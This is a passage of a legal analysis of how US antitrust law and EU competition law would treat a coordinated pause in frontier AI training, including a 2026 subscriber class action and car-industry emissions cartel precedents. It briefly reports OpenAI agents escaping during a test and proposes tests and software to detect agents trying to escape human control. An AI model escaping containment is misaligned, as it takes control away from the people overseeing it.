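David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Antitrust Division, has made the most ambitious argument for the companies. According to Clubic, he wrote on LinkedIn that agreements to prevent a catastrophic risk increase output and promote competition, and that the ancillary restraints doctrine protects them.

The point about output is attractive because it does not ask a court to weigh safety against competition. A catastrophe that destroyed the industry, or its customers, would also destroy everything the industry would have produced. A pause therefore raises expected output if:

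reduction in chance of catastrophe × output a catastrophe would destroy > output lost to the pause

Suppose the industry would otherwise produce the same amount every year for 20 years, and a catastrophe would end production. A six-month stop to all production would lose half a year's output, so it would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.5/20, or 2.5 percentage points. If existing models stayed on sale and only a fifth as much output were lost, a reduction of more than half a percentage point would be enough.

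The arithmetic is sound, but the companies would have to prove that a pause reduces the risk, and nobody knows how to measure the reduction. A six-month delay might allow a breakthrough in alignment or only postpone the same accident. Other industries could also adapt the argument. The oil companies in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940) claimed that unrestrained competition was ruining their industry, and the Supreme Court refused to consider whether they were right. A judge might see Lawrence's argument as the same defence, even though the harm it aims to prevent is greater.

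Lawrence's argument about ancillary restraints depends on what else the companies agree to do. Clubic notes that the argument is much weaker if the pause is the main part of the agreement. A bare pause is the whole agreement, so his argument would work better for a pause attached to a programme of joint testing or research.

When Lawrence was still at the department, he emphasized the safety benefits of competition more. In Rozenshtein, Patja and Lawrence's podcast *The Antitrust Implications of AI Systems with David Lawrence* (2024), he said, speaking personally, that competition among car makers saved many lives beyond what regulation required, and he cited Volvo as a company that advertises safety. The two positions are compatible, because Volvo's customers pay to protect themselves and their families, while a customer has less reason to pay for an AI model that lowers a risk to everyone.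 Lawrence also accepted in 2024 that some market failures need regulation, but he was talking about regulation by the government, which an agreement among A, B and C would not be.

The opposing view is that courts may count only benefits to competition. One of the unnamed antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thought that *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids offsetting harm to competition with other benefits. The same expert warned that allowing it for safety would invite the same argument for whatever social goals were fashionable, and that antitrust agencies lack the expertise to judge such goals. The concern about expertise is reasonable, but a court that refuses to consider the risk of catastrophe in effect treats it as zero.

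### How far social aims count

The companies can take some hope from the Third Circuit's ruling in *United States v. Brown University* (1993). The eight Ivy League universities and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had agreed to base financial aid only on need, and met to decide how much the family of a student admitted to several of them should pay. According to its *Competitive Impact Statement*, the U.S. Department of Justice sued in 1991, alleging that the universities had restrained price competition since at least 1980. The Ivy League universities settled, but MIT went to trial and lost.

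The appeals court reversed that judgment in *U.S. v. Brown*. The judges accepted that financial aid was a form of trade, but thought automatic condemnation was inappropriate in that setting. They also held that the trial judge had not adequately considered MIT's "procompetitive and social welfare justifications", and sent the case back for a fuller analysis.

A, B and C would quote that phrase often, but it may not help them much. The judges distinguished MIT's defence from the engineers', which had assumed that customers would make dangerous choices in a competitive market. MIT said that its agreement gave poorer students a choice of university that the market would have denied them. The social benefit was therefore also a benefit to consumers. A pause temporarily removes a choice, so it differs from MIT's agreement unless the companies can show that it will lead to safer models that customers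 want and would not otherwise get.

MIT is also a charity, whereas frontier developers have investors and sell subscriptions. The ruling does not bind courts in California, where several of the developers are based. MIT settled with the government before any court completed the fuller analysis, so the case never established that a social benefit was enough to win.

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *National Collegiate Athletic Association v. Alston* (2021), the NCAA tried to defend its limits on what colleges could give their athletes, including education-related benefits. The trial court had found that the colleges used their power as buyers to hold compensation down (Hovenkamp 2021, *Alston Antitrust Case*). The NCAA asked for special leniency, arguing that its members were not commercial enterprises and served an educational purpose.

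The justices unanimously refused. They observed that the Court had repeatedly declined to exempt restraints merely because they "serve uniquely important social objectives" (Faegre Drinker, *Supreme Court Decides National Collegiate Athletic Association v. Alston*). Their two examples were the engineers' and trial lawyers' cases. Justice Gorsuch repeated the Act's assumption that "competition is the best method of allocating resources" (quoted in IPWatchdog, 2021) and added that anyone who wants an exception should ask Congress.

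*Alston* therefore makes it hard to dismiss the 1978 ruling as outdated, and a court today would probably give that ruling more weight than *Brown*. But the courts let the NCAA argue that amateur status gave viewers a wider choice by making college sport different from professional sport. Its defence failed largely because much less restrictive rules would have preserved that difference. An AI company would be wise to present safety similarly, as a quality that customers value and that rivals cannot provide separately, and then show why a less restrictive agreement would not provide it.

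### A testing standard compared with a six-month stop

Suppose A, B and C jointly design tests of whether a model can hack, can help with biological weapons or tries to escape human control. Before releasing a model, each company spends about eight weeks running the tests and publishes the results. Alternatively, suppose the three promise that for six months they won't train any model with more than 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

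| What a court would examine | Joint testing standard | Six-month promise |
|---|---|---|
| Joint activity | Designing tests and sharing methods | None apart from stopping |
| Decisions left to each company | What to train, at what size, and when to release it | Only what to do below the limit |
| Effect on customers | Each release comes about eight weeks later, with test results | No larger models from new runs for at least six months |
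| Connection to a danger | Tests examine the model in question | Every large run stops, whatever tests show |
| Milder alternative | Shorter or narrower tests | The testing standard |
| Likely legal test | Rule of reason | Possibly the per se rule |

The testing standard is much easier to defend, because the delay is a side effect of producing information that customers and the public can use. *Antitrust-Compliant AI Industry Self-Regulation* (2021) finds that professional self-regulation that would otherwise be illegal per se can receive rule-of-reason review if it comes from a professional body, does not directly affect price or output, and tries to correct a market failure. The companies are not a professional body in the usual sense, but their standard comes fairly close to meeting the other two conditions. The six-month promise, by contrast, directly limits output. The Mercatus Center,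 a free-market research institute, also lists safety-testing standards among the kinds of AI collaboration that often help competition.

John Bergmayer of the consumer group Public Knowledge told Clubic that the companies had put themselves in a difficult position by talking about a slowdown. They could have emphasised joint safety protocols and let slower releases follow. This is good legal advice, but changing the description without changing the agreement would not help much. If A, B and C chose eight weeks because they wanted that much delay, and the tests took only three days, a court could treat the standard as a disguised output restriction.

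Even a sincere standard can be unlawful if a company uses it to exclude a rival. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring packed a standards meeting with people who would vote against plastic pipes. They raised concerns about fire safety, but they also clearly stood to gain from the result. The Supreme Court recognised that an agreement on a standard is implicitly an agreement not to make or sell certain products, and that courts tolerate this only where fair procedures keep interested companies from biasing the outcome. A standard that only A's models could pass would be open to the same complaint. Madhavi Singh, writing in the competition journal ProMarket about Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos model, warned that security can be a pretext. She wanted any limit on output to restrict competition no more than strictly necessary.

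The testing standard is also a much weaker pause. After the initial eight-week delay, releases can arrive at the same rate as before, and the companies can train larger models throughout. A test before release also doesn't protect anyone from a model that causes harm inside the company, as OpenAI's agents did in July when they escaped during a test. A, B and C could argue that they needed to stop training for this reason, but they would have to show that testing models before internal use, or stopping training only for models that failed, would leave a serious danger.

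A court would then look closely at motive and effects, including who chose the six months and the FLOP limit, and whether safety staff or sales managers asked for them. The frontier run in the earlier example uses 348 million chip-hours. At an assumed $2 each, postponing it would delay about $700 million of spending, and the company could use the chips to earn money from customers in the meantime. Emails in which staff celebrated that saving, or the protection of an existing lead, would badly damage a safety defence. Outside evaluators' records of a specific danger, and records of what each company did about it during the six months, would help the defence.

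The companies' combined market share also matters. Under the rule of reason, it is harder to show that a pause harmed customers if they could still buy a new model from Meta or another developer outside the agreement. But those developers would also keep advancing, so leaving them out can make the pause less useful.

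## The class action over the September 2026 slowdown statements

Four paying subscribers filed the class action over the September statements on 18 September 2026, in the federal court for the Northern District of California, against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). The main dispute is whether the companies agreed to anything. A court would consider their reasons for a pause only after a plaintiff had shown that they agreed to one.

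### What the subscribers claim

The four plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to sue on behalf of all U.S. subscribers, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* that the plaintiffs are in Florida and California. They can represent the other subscribers only if a judge certifies the class.

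The plaintiffs say the companies made the agreement largely on 12 September, when Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" and Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed it. They also cite a July statement about "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, as reported in TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that they date the coordination from that statement, which appears to be the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. Individual employees and executives signed the letter, although Tom's Hardware describes the signatories as the leading laboratories. An engineer's signature does not normally commit an employer, though a chief executive's may be some evidence of what the company intends.

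The claimed injury is that a slower pace would make paid subscriptions less valuable. In a passage quoted in Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that an agreement among the chief rivals that progress "should be slower than competition would otherwise produce" harms consumers. CBS News did not report which remedy they want. Federal law offers triple damages for past losses and injunctions (court orders) against threatened ones.

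The subscribers complain that rivals have substituted "collective restraint for individual accountability". They do not object to one company slowing down alone for safety reasons, or to companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation or even an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says he is frightened of AI too. He told reporters that it could "kill us all" if private agreements among the companies controlled safety.

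The companies' lawyers will probably ask why people who fear frontier AI want better models sooner. The question is awkward in public but matters less in court, because *Professional Engineers* lets a judge refuse to weigh the danger at all.

### The November ruling on SpaceXAI

The only reported ruling so far concerns procedure. SpaceXAI asked the court to separate the claims against it from the rest. It also sought arbitration, in which a private arbitrator replaces the court. *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026) reported on 27 October that the subscribers opposed both requests. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on 16 November that the judge had refused to separate the claims. By early December, the press had reported neither a motion to dismiss nor a ruling on the merits.

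Federal rules let plaintiffs sue several defendants together if the claims arise from the same events and raise a common question. Here the plaintiffs allege a single agreement among all four companies, so separate cases would cover much of the same evidence whether or not the allegation is true. SpaceXAI's defeat therefore does not mean the judge thinks the companies agreed to anything.

A judge in the same district reached the opposite result in a June copyright case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic, Nvidia Sway Judge to Split Authors’ AI Copyright Suit* (2026). Authors had sued Anthropic, Google, xAI and others together, alleging that each had used the same library of pirated books, but the judge thought this was not enough to combine the claims. Companies can copy from the same library independently, whereas a conspiracy requires at least two participants.

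Arbitration could affect the outcome more. Many consumer contracts require it and forbid class actions, and a single subscriber's claim is worth too little to interest most lawyers. But someone who pays only for Claude presumably has no contract with SpaceXAI.

ChatGPT subscribers raised similar questions in an earlier suit. They accused Microsoft in 2025 of using an exclusive contract to restrict OpenAI's supply of computing power, according to *Antitrust Lawsuit Claims Microsoft Has Artificially Inflated ChatGPT Prices*. They said this raised ChatGPT's price and limited its output and quality. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that a California federal judge refused to send their claims to arbitration but dismissed the antitrust claim. The dismissal is discouraging for the September plaintiffs, but their case is quite different. They allege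 an agreement among rivals to hold back, whereas Microsoft's contract was with a company it both supplied and competed with.

### Whether endorsing a plan is agreeing to it

When Musk wrote "Dario is right", he agreed with Amodei's opinion, but people can share an opinion without committing themselves to act on it. Section 1 requires "a conscious commitment to a common scheme", as the Supreme Court put it in *Monsanto v. Spray-Rite* (1984).

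*Twombly* gives some idea of how much a complaint must contain. Customers had accused the regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. They showed that each company had stayed out, and they quoted the head of Qwest as saying that competing in a neighbour's territory might bring in a quick dollar "but that doesn't make it right". The Supreme Court found this insufficient, because former monopolies had obvious reasons of their own not to enter each other's territories. It added that the trial judge could read the whole newspaper article the quotation came from. The AI companies would likewise want the judge to read the September statements in full.

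The September case is almost the reverse of *Twombly*, which involved much parallel conduct but little sign of an agreement. Here the leaders of four rivals publicly supported one plan on the same day, but their companies have done little in parallel since. The endorsements are better evidence of an agreement than the Qwest remark, because three of the executives were answering a rival's specific proposal. But their replies contained no date and no limit, so it is unclear what a company would have to do to break the supposed agreement. In *Interstate Circuit*, by contrast, the film distributors knew which terms the cinema chain wanted and imposed them.

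Altman's reply could support either side. According to Fortune, he wrote that OpenAI saw no need to wait for a new law or an antitrust exemption, which the subscribers can present as a decision to go ahead together without permission. But his most definite promise was to give outside evaluators employee-like access, as Anthropic had. That part of the exchange looks most like an offer and an acceptance, yet admitting evaluators takes nothing away from customers. Amodei's request for a government waiver is also ambiguous. It shows that he knew some conversations among laboratories might be illegal, but it also suggests that he had not yet acted, because people usually ask for permission first.

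The July statement may be more damaging. The Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind the court in this case, considered parallel conduct in *In re Musical Instruments* (2015). It recognised that companies in a concentrated industry often follow one another without any agreement. But it said that extreme action against a company's own interest could suggest an agreement, if no rational company would risk taking that action alone. If developers say that competition keeps each of them from slowing down alone, and then all slow down at once, a plaintiff can ask what changed. The prisoner's dilemma, the usual argument for a coordinated pause, would then help to prove the coordination, but only if the developers had actually slowed down.

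Public statements have helped support a similar case before. In 2015 passengers accused American, Delta, Southwest and United of keeping fares high by limiting seats, and relied partly on executives' public praise for "capacity discipline". The next year a federal judge in Washington refused to dismiss the case, and Southwest and American later settled for a total of $60 million without admitting wrongdoing. But those passengers could point to actual limits on seats.

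The September complaint looks weaker than that, and a judge could reasonably dismiss it but let the subscribers refile with more facts. If it survives, the subscribers can demand the companies' internal messages, including any about the private talks in September on a new safety body. Those messages may harm the companies more than anything their leaders posted in public.

### Three ways that A, B and C might stop

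Suppose A stops a training run after its agents escape, and B and C read A's report and stop their own runs. *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson* (1993), a case about cigarette prices, supports them. The Supreme Court described how companies in a concentrated market may keep prices high just by recognising their shared interests, and called this "not in itself unlawful". It would be odd for a court to treat companies more harshly for watching one another's pauses than for watching one another's prices.

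C should still record why it paused. A pause that begins after an internal safety review and ends once C has fixed the problem looks independent, while three pauses that all begin on the same day and last exactly 90 days look planned. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026 would be fairly easy to defend because they covered different work, lasted different lengths of time, and came just after each company had security failures of its own.

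Suppose A announces, "We will stop all runs above 2 × 10^26 FLOP if B and C do." There is no agreement until somebody accepts, so the announcement alone does not violate Section 1. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might still act, because a separate law against unfair methods of competition lets it challenge an invitation to collude.

In 2004 the chief executive of Valassis, one of only two American publishers of newspaper coupon inserts, used a conference call with stock analysts to set out the terms on which the company would end its price war with its rival. The FTC treated this as an invitation to collude, and Valassis settled in 2006. The FTC did not have to show that the rival had accepted. Subscribers cannot sue under the FTC Act, so an unanswered offer would expose A mainly to the government.

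If B replies "agreed" and stops, it is in nearly the same position as a company that has signed a contract. If B says nothing but stops the next day, a plaintiff would rely on *Interstate Circuit*, in which knowingly joining the plan was enough. B would then want to show that it had a reason to stop regardless of what A did. A's offer makes this harder, because A has said publicly that it is waiting for B. Anthropic's June promise is a conditional offer of this kind, though no other frontier developer has publicly accepted it.

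If the companies had signed a monitored pause, nobody would dispute that an agreement existed, and the parties would go straight to arguing about the per se rule and the companies' justifications. Monitoring would also help the subscribers prove their losses. The auditor's files would show when each run stopped, how many chips went idle and when training resumed, and an economist could use them to estimate how late the next model was. The companies could ask the court to keep the files from the public, but would probably have to give them to the plaintiffs' lawyers.

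### Whether subscribers have lost anything

The fact that no slowdown has happened yet is only a partial defence. An agreement can violate Section 1 before anyone carries it out, but a private plaintiff seeking damages must show an injury to business or property. In *Reiter v. Sonotone* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a consumer who pays too much because of an antitrust violation has suffered such an injury. A subscriber who gets a worse service for the same price could make a similar argument.

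The timing is a problem for the subscribers, who sued six days after Amodei's essay, when the exchange could hardly have delayed any model. They claimed that the slowdown would reduce the value of their subscriptions, which suits an injunction better than damages because a threatened loss can be enough for an injunction. A judge could forbid the companies to carry out an agreement, but it would be much harder to order them to train faster or to stop Amodei from arguing that everyone should slow down.

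Later events may strengthen the subscribers' case. Anthropic has since delayed its next pre-training run, and OpenAI paused some training after the incident of 20 September. The subscribers could add these delays to their complaint, but they would have to show that the delays resulted from an agreement, and the incident is an obvious alternative explanation for OpenAI's pause.

Even if they proved this, they would have to put a price on the delay. A simple estimate would be:

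loss = number of subscribers × months of delay × extra monthly value of the delayed model

If 10 million subscribers waited three months for a model worth an extra $5 a month to each of them, the loss would be $150 million, or $450 million when tripled. These figures are invented, and the companies would contest any real ones. A six-week delay to pre-training may delay the release by less than six weeks, because a company can add chips or shorten later stages. The company might also use the chips freed by the delay to give subscribers faster answers or higher usage limits in the meantime, which would offset part of the loss.

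The value of a better model also varies among subscribers. A programmer might pay another $50 a month for it, while someone who uses a chatbot to draft emails might not notice the difference. This makes a class action harder, because the questions common to all subscribers must outweigh the individual ones. The subscribers could reply that new models push down the price of older ones, so even undemanding customers lose money from a delay. They would need evidence of how prices moved after earlier releases.

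The companies might also argue that subscribers pay by the month, receive the models on offer and can cancel at any time. But a cartel's customers also receive what they pay for, and cancelling Claude does not help much if ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok are being held back too.

### The protection for petitioning government

Part of what the executives said is protected because they were asking for government action. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), railway companies had campaigned together for laws that would hurt the trucking industry. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not forbid competitors from seeking legislation together, even if they want it to harm a rival. A, B and C can therefore jointly ask Congress for a compulsory waiting period between models. The subscribers lose little by conceding this point, since they would probably have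 lost it anyway.

The companies could not agree to observe the waiting period while Congress was still deciding. The trial lawyers in Washington, D.C., argued that their boycott was protected because they wanted the city to raise their fees by law. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the lawyers were using the boycott itself to obtain the legislation.

The protection may not keep the July letter out of the trial either. Its signatories were asking for US government support, so the letter itself can hardly be the violation. But *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) allows judges to admit evidence of lobbying if it helps show the purpose of other dealings and is not unduly prejudicial. So the subscribers could still use the letter's line about competitive pressure to explain why the companies might have wanted an agreement.

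On 12 November four non-profit groups brought a second lawsuit against the same companies, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, in a California state court, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. They say the companies are endangering public health, and they want a judge to stop all five from developing or deploying new models. If the judge ordered this, the companies would be obeying a court, and their subscribers would have no agreement to challenge. If the companies instead settled the case by jointly promising to pause, the subscribers could argue that the settlement was an agreement among competitors.

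## Car makers that agreed to hold back emissions technology

The closest precedents for an agreement to slow a technology come from the car industry. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused manufacturers of jointly holding back equipment that cleans exhaust fumes, as did the European Commission in 2021. In 2019 the Justice Department investigated four car makers that had promised to pollute less.

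### The American smog case

In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association under Section 1 of the Sherman Act. Time's *Autos* reported that they were accused of "hindering and delaying" antipollution devices as far back as 1953. *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (C.D. Cal. 1970) describes the government's allegation as a conspiracy to end competition in researching, making and installing the devices, and in buying patents on them from outsiders.

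The alleged scheme included a 1955 agreement that let each company use the others' pollution-control patents. A company that invented a better device had to share it, so it gained little by being first. The government also alleged that in 1964 the companies agreed to tell California they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 model year. After the state approved devices from independent suppliers, the companies fitted controls to their 1966 models.

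Time noted that the federal government had encouraged the car makers to work together on these devices. The Justice Department still sued, since encouraging joint research did not mean approving an agreement to delay the technology.

A grand jury had investigated for 18 months without returning an indictment. In October 1969 the companies settled the civil case without admitting wrongdoing, through a consent decree, a court order that both sides accept without a trial. New York, Los Angeles County and others tried to join the case to force a trial or an admission, either of which would have helped them claim triple damages, but the judge refused to let them join. In 1976 an appeals court dismissed separate suits by 22 states and many others, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1976).

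The decree barred the companies from sharing confidential emissions technology and from presenting a united front to regulators (Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of the United States* (1981)). A later version, the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982), still barred them from agreeing to limit the development of pollution controls or to delay installing them, but it let them do otherwise lawful research together. The Justice Department could inspect the companies' records and question their employees. An auditor of an AI pause would want similar powers, but would use them to confirm that the companies were all holding back.

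The companies settled, so no court decided whether they had broken the law. The case mainly shows that the government was willing to treat a shared timetable for a technology as a conspiracy.

### Tank sizes in German diesel cars

The European case did end in a finding of guilt. Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs. Selective catalytic reduction (SCR) removes them by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust. A car that uses more AdBlue can clean its exhaust better, but it needs a larger tank or more frequent refills:

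AdBlue used per kilometre = tank size / distance between refills

For example, a 16-litre tank that has to last 16,000 kilometres allows one litre per 1,000 kilometres. Manufacturers that agree on both the tank size and the distance it must last also set roughly how much cleaning their cars can do.

From June 2009 to October 2014, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group coordinated tank sizes and refill distances for selective catalytic reduction (SCR) systems, which clean diesel exhaust, and exchanged their assumptions about average consumption, according to the European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021). It was lawful for their engineers to meet to develop these systems, but the companies broke the law when they used the meetings to avoid competing to clean exhaust better than required, although they had the technology to do so (EU Reporter's *Commission fines car manufacturers €875 million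 for restricting competition in emission cleaning*). The Commission did not accuse them of coordinating on the software that some manufacturers used to cheat emissions tests, according to EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce.

The European Commission fined Volkswagen €502.3 million and BMW €372.8 million, according to Reed Smith's *EC imposes 875 million cartel fine on car manufacturers* (2021). Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had reported the cartel. Volkswagen got a 45% reduction for helping the investigation and a further 10% for settling (Portolano Cavallo's *For the first time the European Commission fines car manufacturers for collusion*). The Commission also cut the fines by 20% because it had never before punished a cartel solely for limiting technical development (Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory*). Now that this precedent exists, AI companies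 probably could not rely on the same reduction.

Daimler's immunity suggests another way to cheat on a pause. If A, B and C paused in secret, C could report the agreement to the Commission, escape a fine and resume training while A and B dealt with the investigation. This is much less likely to work with a public pause, because the Commission offers immunity to companies that reveal secret cartels, and C would have little to reveal.

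The Commission could still fine C for joining a pause that C was secretly violating. BMW Group had to pay a fine even though it says that it always built tanks well above the agreed sizes and that the Commission recognised this.

### What the Commission left alone

On the day of the decision, the Commission's competition department told the car makers in writing that it saw no reason to pursue eight other things they had done together. These included developing a common software platform for dosing AdBlue, which each company adapted to its own cars, and standardising the filler neck so that drivers could use any bottle or pump. The car makers had also drawn up joint specifications for parts, but these were minimum requirements, and each company could demand more.

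The companies could concentrate their joint research on liquid SCR systems because each remained free to develop other technologies. They could discuss quality standards for AdBlue and how a car should warn its driver to refill, since the officials doubted that refill warnings affected which car customers chose. They could pool demand estimates to plan a supply network if the figures were anonymous and combined. They could also agree on a common position on future emissions laws, but could not use those discussions to coordinate what they did in the market.

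Most of these reasons concern whether each company could still do better than the others. By that standard, A, B and C could build common software for detecting AI agents that try to escape, adapt it to their own models, and agree on a minimum set of safety tests. They could also concentrate joint research on one alignment method if each could still pursue others. A pause is different because each company promises not to go beyond the agreed limit.

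The letter is useful evidence of how European officials think, but it was not a formal Commission decision, and it refers to guidelines that the Commission has since replaced.

### The inquiry into the California agreement

In July 2019 Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen announced that they would voluntarily meet California's targets for fuel economy and emissions, which were stricter than those the Trump administration wanted. The Justice Department opened an antitrust inquiry. DW reported that critics called the inquiry a "nakedly political use" of the department's resources. The department dropped it in February 2020 (The Japan Times (2020)).

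In a letter to Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, the U.S. Department of Justice (2020) explained that it became suspicious because all four companies had signed the announcement in a single block, under the words "we all agree". Investigators then found that each company had agreed only with California, not with the other three.

The department did not accept that the environmental aim or California's involvement would have made such an agreement lawful. It quoted the Supreme Court's *Socony* decision, which held that officials who "winked at" a price-fixing scheme could not give the companies immunity by doing so. California's involvement would have protected the car makers only if the agreement had qualified under one of two narrow doctrines, which cover conduct that a state authorises and supervises, and petitioning the government.

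The department denied that politics had guided it. But a few days later John Elias, an official in its Antitrust Division, told a House committee that political appointees had ordered the inquiry the day after President Trump attacked the deal on Twitter in late August. According to the department's letter, the first steps came in early August, before Trump's tweets. Whichever account is right, companies that agree on something the president opposes can expect officials to examine their press releases closely.

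The outcome suggests that a pause would be safer if A, B and C each signed a separate agreement with a government, with the same limits but no promises to one another. This resembles the 2023 scheme's mutual auditor, and it has the same weakness if each company's promise depends on the others'. But a government has its own reasons to want a pause and its own power to negotiate, so a plaintiff would find it harder to portray the government as a go-between for the companies. If a pause were ever added to the White House accord, the companies would be wise to word it as separate commitments and avoid "we".

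### Comparing the car cases with a pause

| | American smog case | German diesel case | California agreement | AI pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the companies held back | Pollution controls, allegedly | Cleaning beyond the legal minimum | Pollution | More capable models |
| Who stood to gain | Car makers, through lower costs | Car makers, through lower costs and smaller tanks | The public, and car makers that wanted predictable rules | The public, if the risk falls, and perhaps companies with a lead |
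| What the public knew | The joint research, but not the alleged delay | Nothing about the tank agreement | The terms, from the start | The terms, if the companies publish them |
| Government's part | Encouraged joint research | None in the agreement | California was the other party | Depends on the form of the pause |

The main difference is that the smog and diesel agreements held back pollution controls, while a pause would hold back the product that creates the danger. According to Clubic, Mark Zuckerberg drew a similar distinction, saying that giving up on better cars is very different from refusing to sell faster ones until they are safe. In the two pollution cases, the authorities could say that competition would have led to cleaner air, whereas A, B and C would argue that competition makes AI more dangerous.

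That helps show that their motive is better than the car makers', but not that their agreement is lawful. Buyers of a delayed AI model also lose something competition would have given them. Publishing the terms would make a cartel less plausible and let outsiders object, but it would also give a plaintiff written evidence of the agreement.

Roger Alford, the former Justice Department official who has criticised agreements to reduce output for social aims, warned of a risk closer to the German case. According to Clubic, he said laboratories that agreed not to deploy safety measures could be accused of quality manipulation, in which competitors agree not to improve their products.

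No AI company has proposed an agreement to withhold safety measures, but one could result from well-meant common standards like those that Altman and Brockman want. If A, B and C agreed that eight weeks of testing was enough and that nobody would advertise doing more, they would turn a minimum into a maximum, much as the German car makers did with the legal emissions limit. A pause on all releases could also delay a model that resisted misuse better than its predecessor. A pause agreement should therefore let each company test for longer and deploy any safety improvement during the pause.

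### Technical development under Article 101

The Commission fined the car makers under Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which prohibits agreements that restrict competition and may affect trade between member states. Its examples include agreements to limit or control production, markets, technical development or investment (Bristows' *European Commission requires diesel car makers to clean up their act*). A six-month promise not to train any model with more than 2 × 10^26 FLOP would limit technical development and probably investment.

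The Commission treated the AdBlue agreement as a restriction by object, which European law considers harmful enough by nature that the Commission need not prove its effects. It must prove them for other agreements, known as restrictions by effect. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice also found a restriction by object in a plan by Ireland's beef processors to cut capacity by about a quarter. The industry had too many plants, and a government task force had supported reducing them. The Court held that a good aim did not change the agreement's object. The processors could rely on their reasons only when claiming an exemption.

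A, B and C would probably be in the same position. They might cite *Wouters* (2002), in which the Court accepted some restrictions imposed by the Dutch bar because lawyers needed them to practise properly. But in its 2023 *European Superleague* judgment, the Court ruled that this reasoning cannot justify a restriction by object.

Public statements alone would be harder for the Commission to punish. In a 1993 case about wood pulp producers that had announced similar prices in advance, the Court held that parallel conduct proves coordination only if there is no other plausible explanation. The executives who endorsed Amodei's essay could say that they simply agreed with it, at least until their companies began to act together.

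### The four conditions for an exemption

Even a restriction by object can be lawful in Europe if it meets the four conditions in Article 101(3). The companies must prove that their agreement improves production or distribution or promotes technical or economic progress, that consumers receive a fair share of the benefit, that every restriction is indispensable, and that competition survives in a substantial part of the market. An American court applying the per se rule would not consider this defence.

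The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors explain how it applies these conditions. A chapter on sustainability agreements covers environmental and social aims, including human rights, but the guidelines do not discuss an AI pause. The Commission might or might not count AI safety among these aims. Either way, the chapter's reasoning would help A, B and C, because it addresses products that harm people other than the buyer.

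To show progress, the companies would have to prove that safer AI is a benefit the law recognises and that a pause would bring it about. The EU's 2023 regulation on joint research, which Felstead quotes, lists the expected benefits to consumers as new or better products, quicker launches or lower prices. A pause alone would slow launches. A pause combined with joint research on controlling AI agents would fit better, but the regulation's automatic exemption would still not apply, because it excludes agreements whose purpose is to limit output and covers competitors only if their combined market share is no more than 25%.

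The benefit must also reach the customers who bear the cost. The guidelines allow the companies to count benefits to society if those customers share in them substantially. The Commission's example is drivers who buy cleaner fuel and also breathe the cleaner air. European users of AI models would likewise be among the people whom a pause protected. It would leave them better off if:

reduction in chance of catastrophe × loss to each customer > value to each customer of having the model sooner

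Suppose the delay costs a customer €15 and a catastrophe would cost that customer €50,000. For customers to benefit overall, the pause would have to reduce the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.03 percentage points. The required reduction is small, but the Commission wants concrete, verifiable benefits, and nobody can measure a change in risk that small. The companies would do better with a pause tied to a specific fault, because they could show that the fault existed and that they had fixed it.

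European law is most helpful on indispensability. Under the guidelines, companies may need to cooperate because the first to adopt a costly improvement would lose business to the others. This prisoner's dilemma could help to justify the agreement in Europe, although it would mostly help the plaintiff in an American case.

The companies would still have to explain why existing law was not enough. Felstead notes that the EU's AI Act already requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce their risks. The Commission would also ask why the companies had to stop every large training run instead of only those with a known danger.

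The last condition may be easier to meet. The guidelines allow an agreement to cover a whole industry if its members still compete vigorously on something important. They also allow a temporary loss of competition if it has no later effect. During a pause, A, B and C could still compete on price, speed and service. But if A was two months ahead when the pause began and B would otherwise have caught up, the pause might preserve A's lead for years.

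A joint testing standard would again be easier to defend. The guidelines offer an informal safe harbour for sustainability standards that companies develop openly and adopt voluntarily. Participants must be free to exceed the standard, outsiders must have access to it, and companies can exchange only the sensitive information they need. The standard must also not significantly raise prices or reduce quality, unless the participants together hold no more than 20% of the market. Even if AI testing doesn't count as a sustainability standard, A, B and C could use these conditions as a guide. In *The car emission cleaning cartel*, the law firm Ashurst drew a related warning from the German case that a sustainability agreement must not be cover for a cartel.

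### Why an American waiver would not bind the Commission

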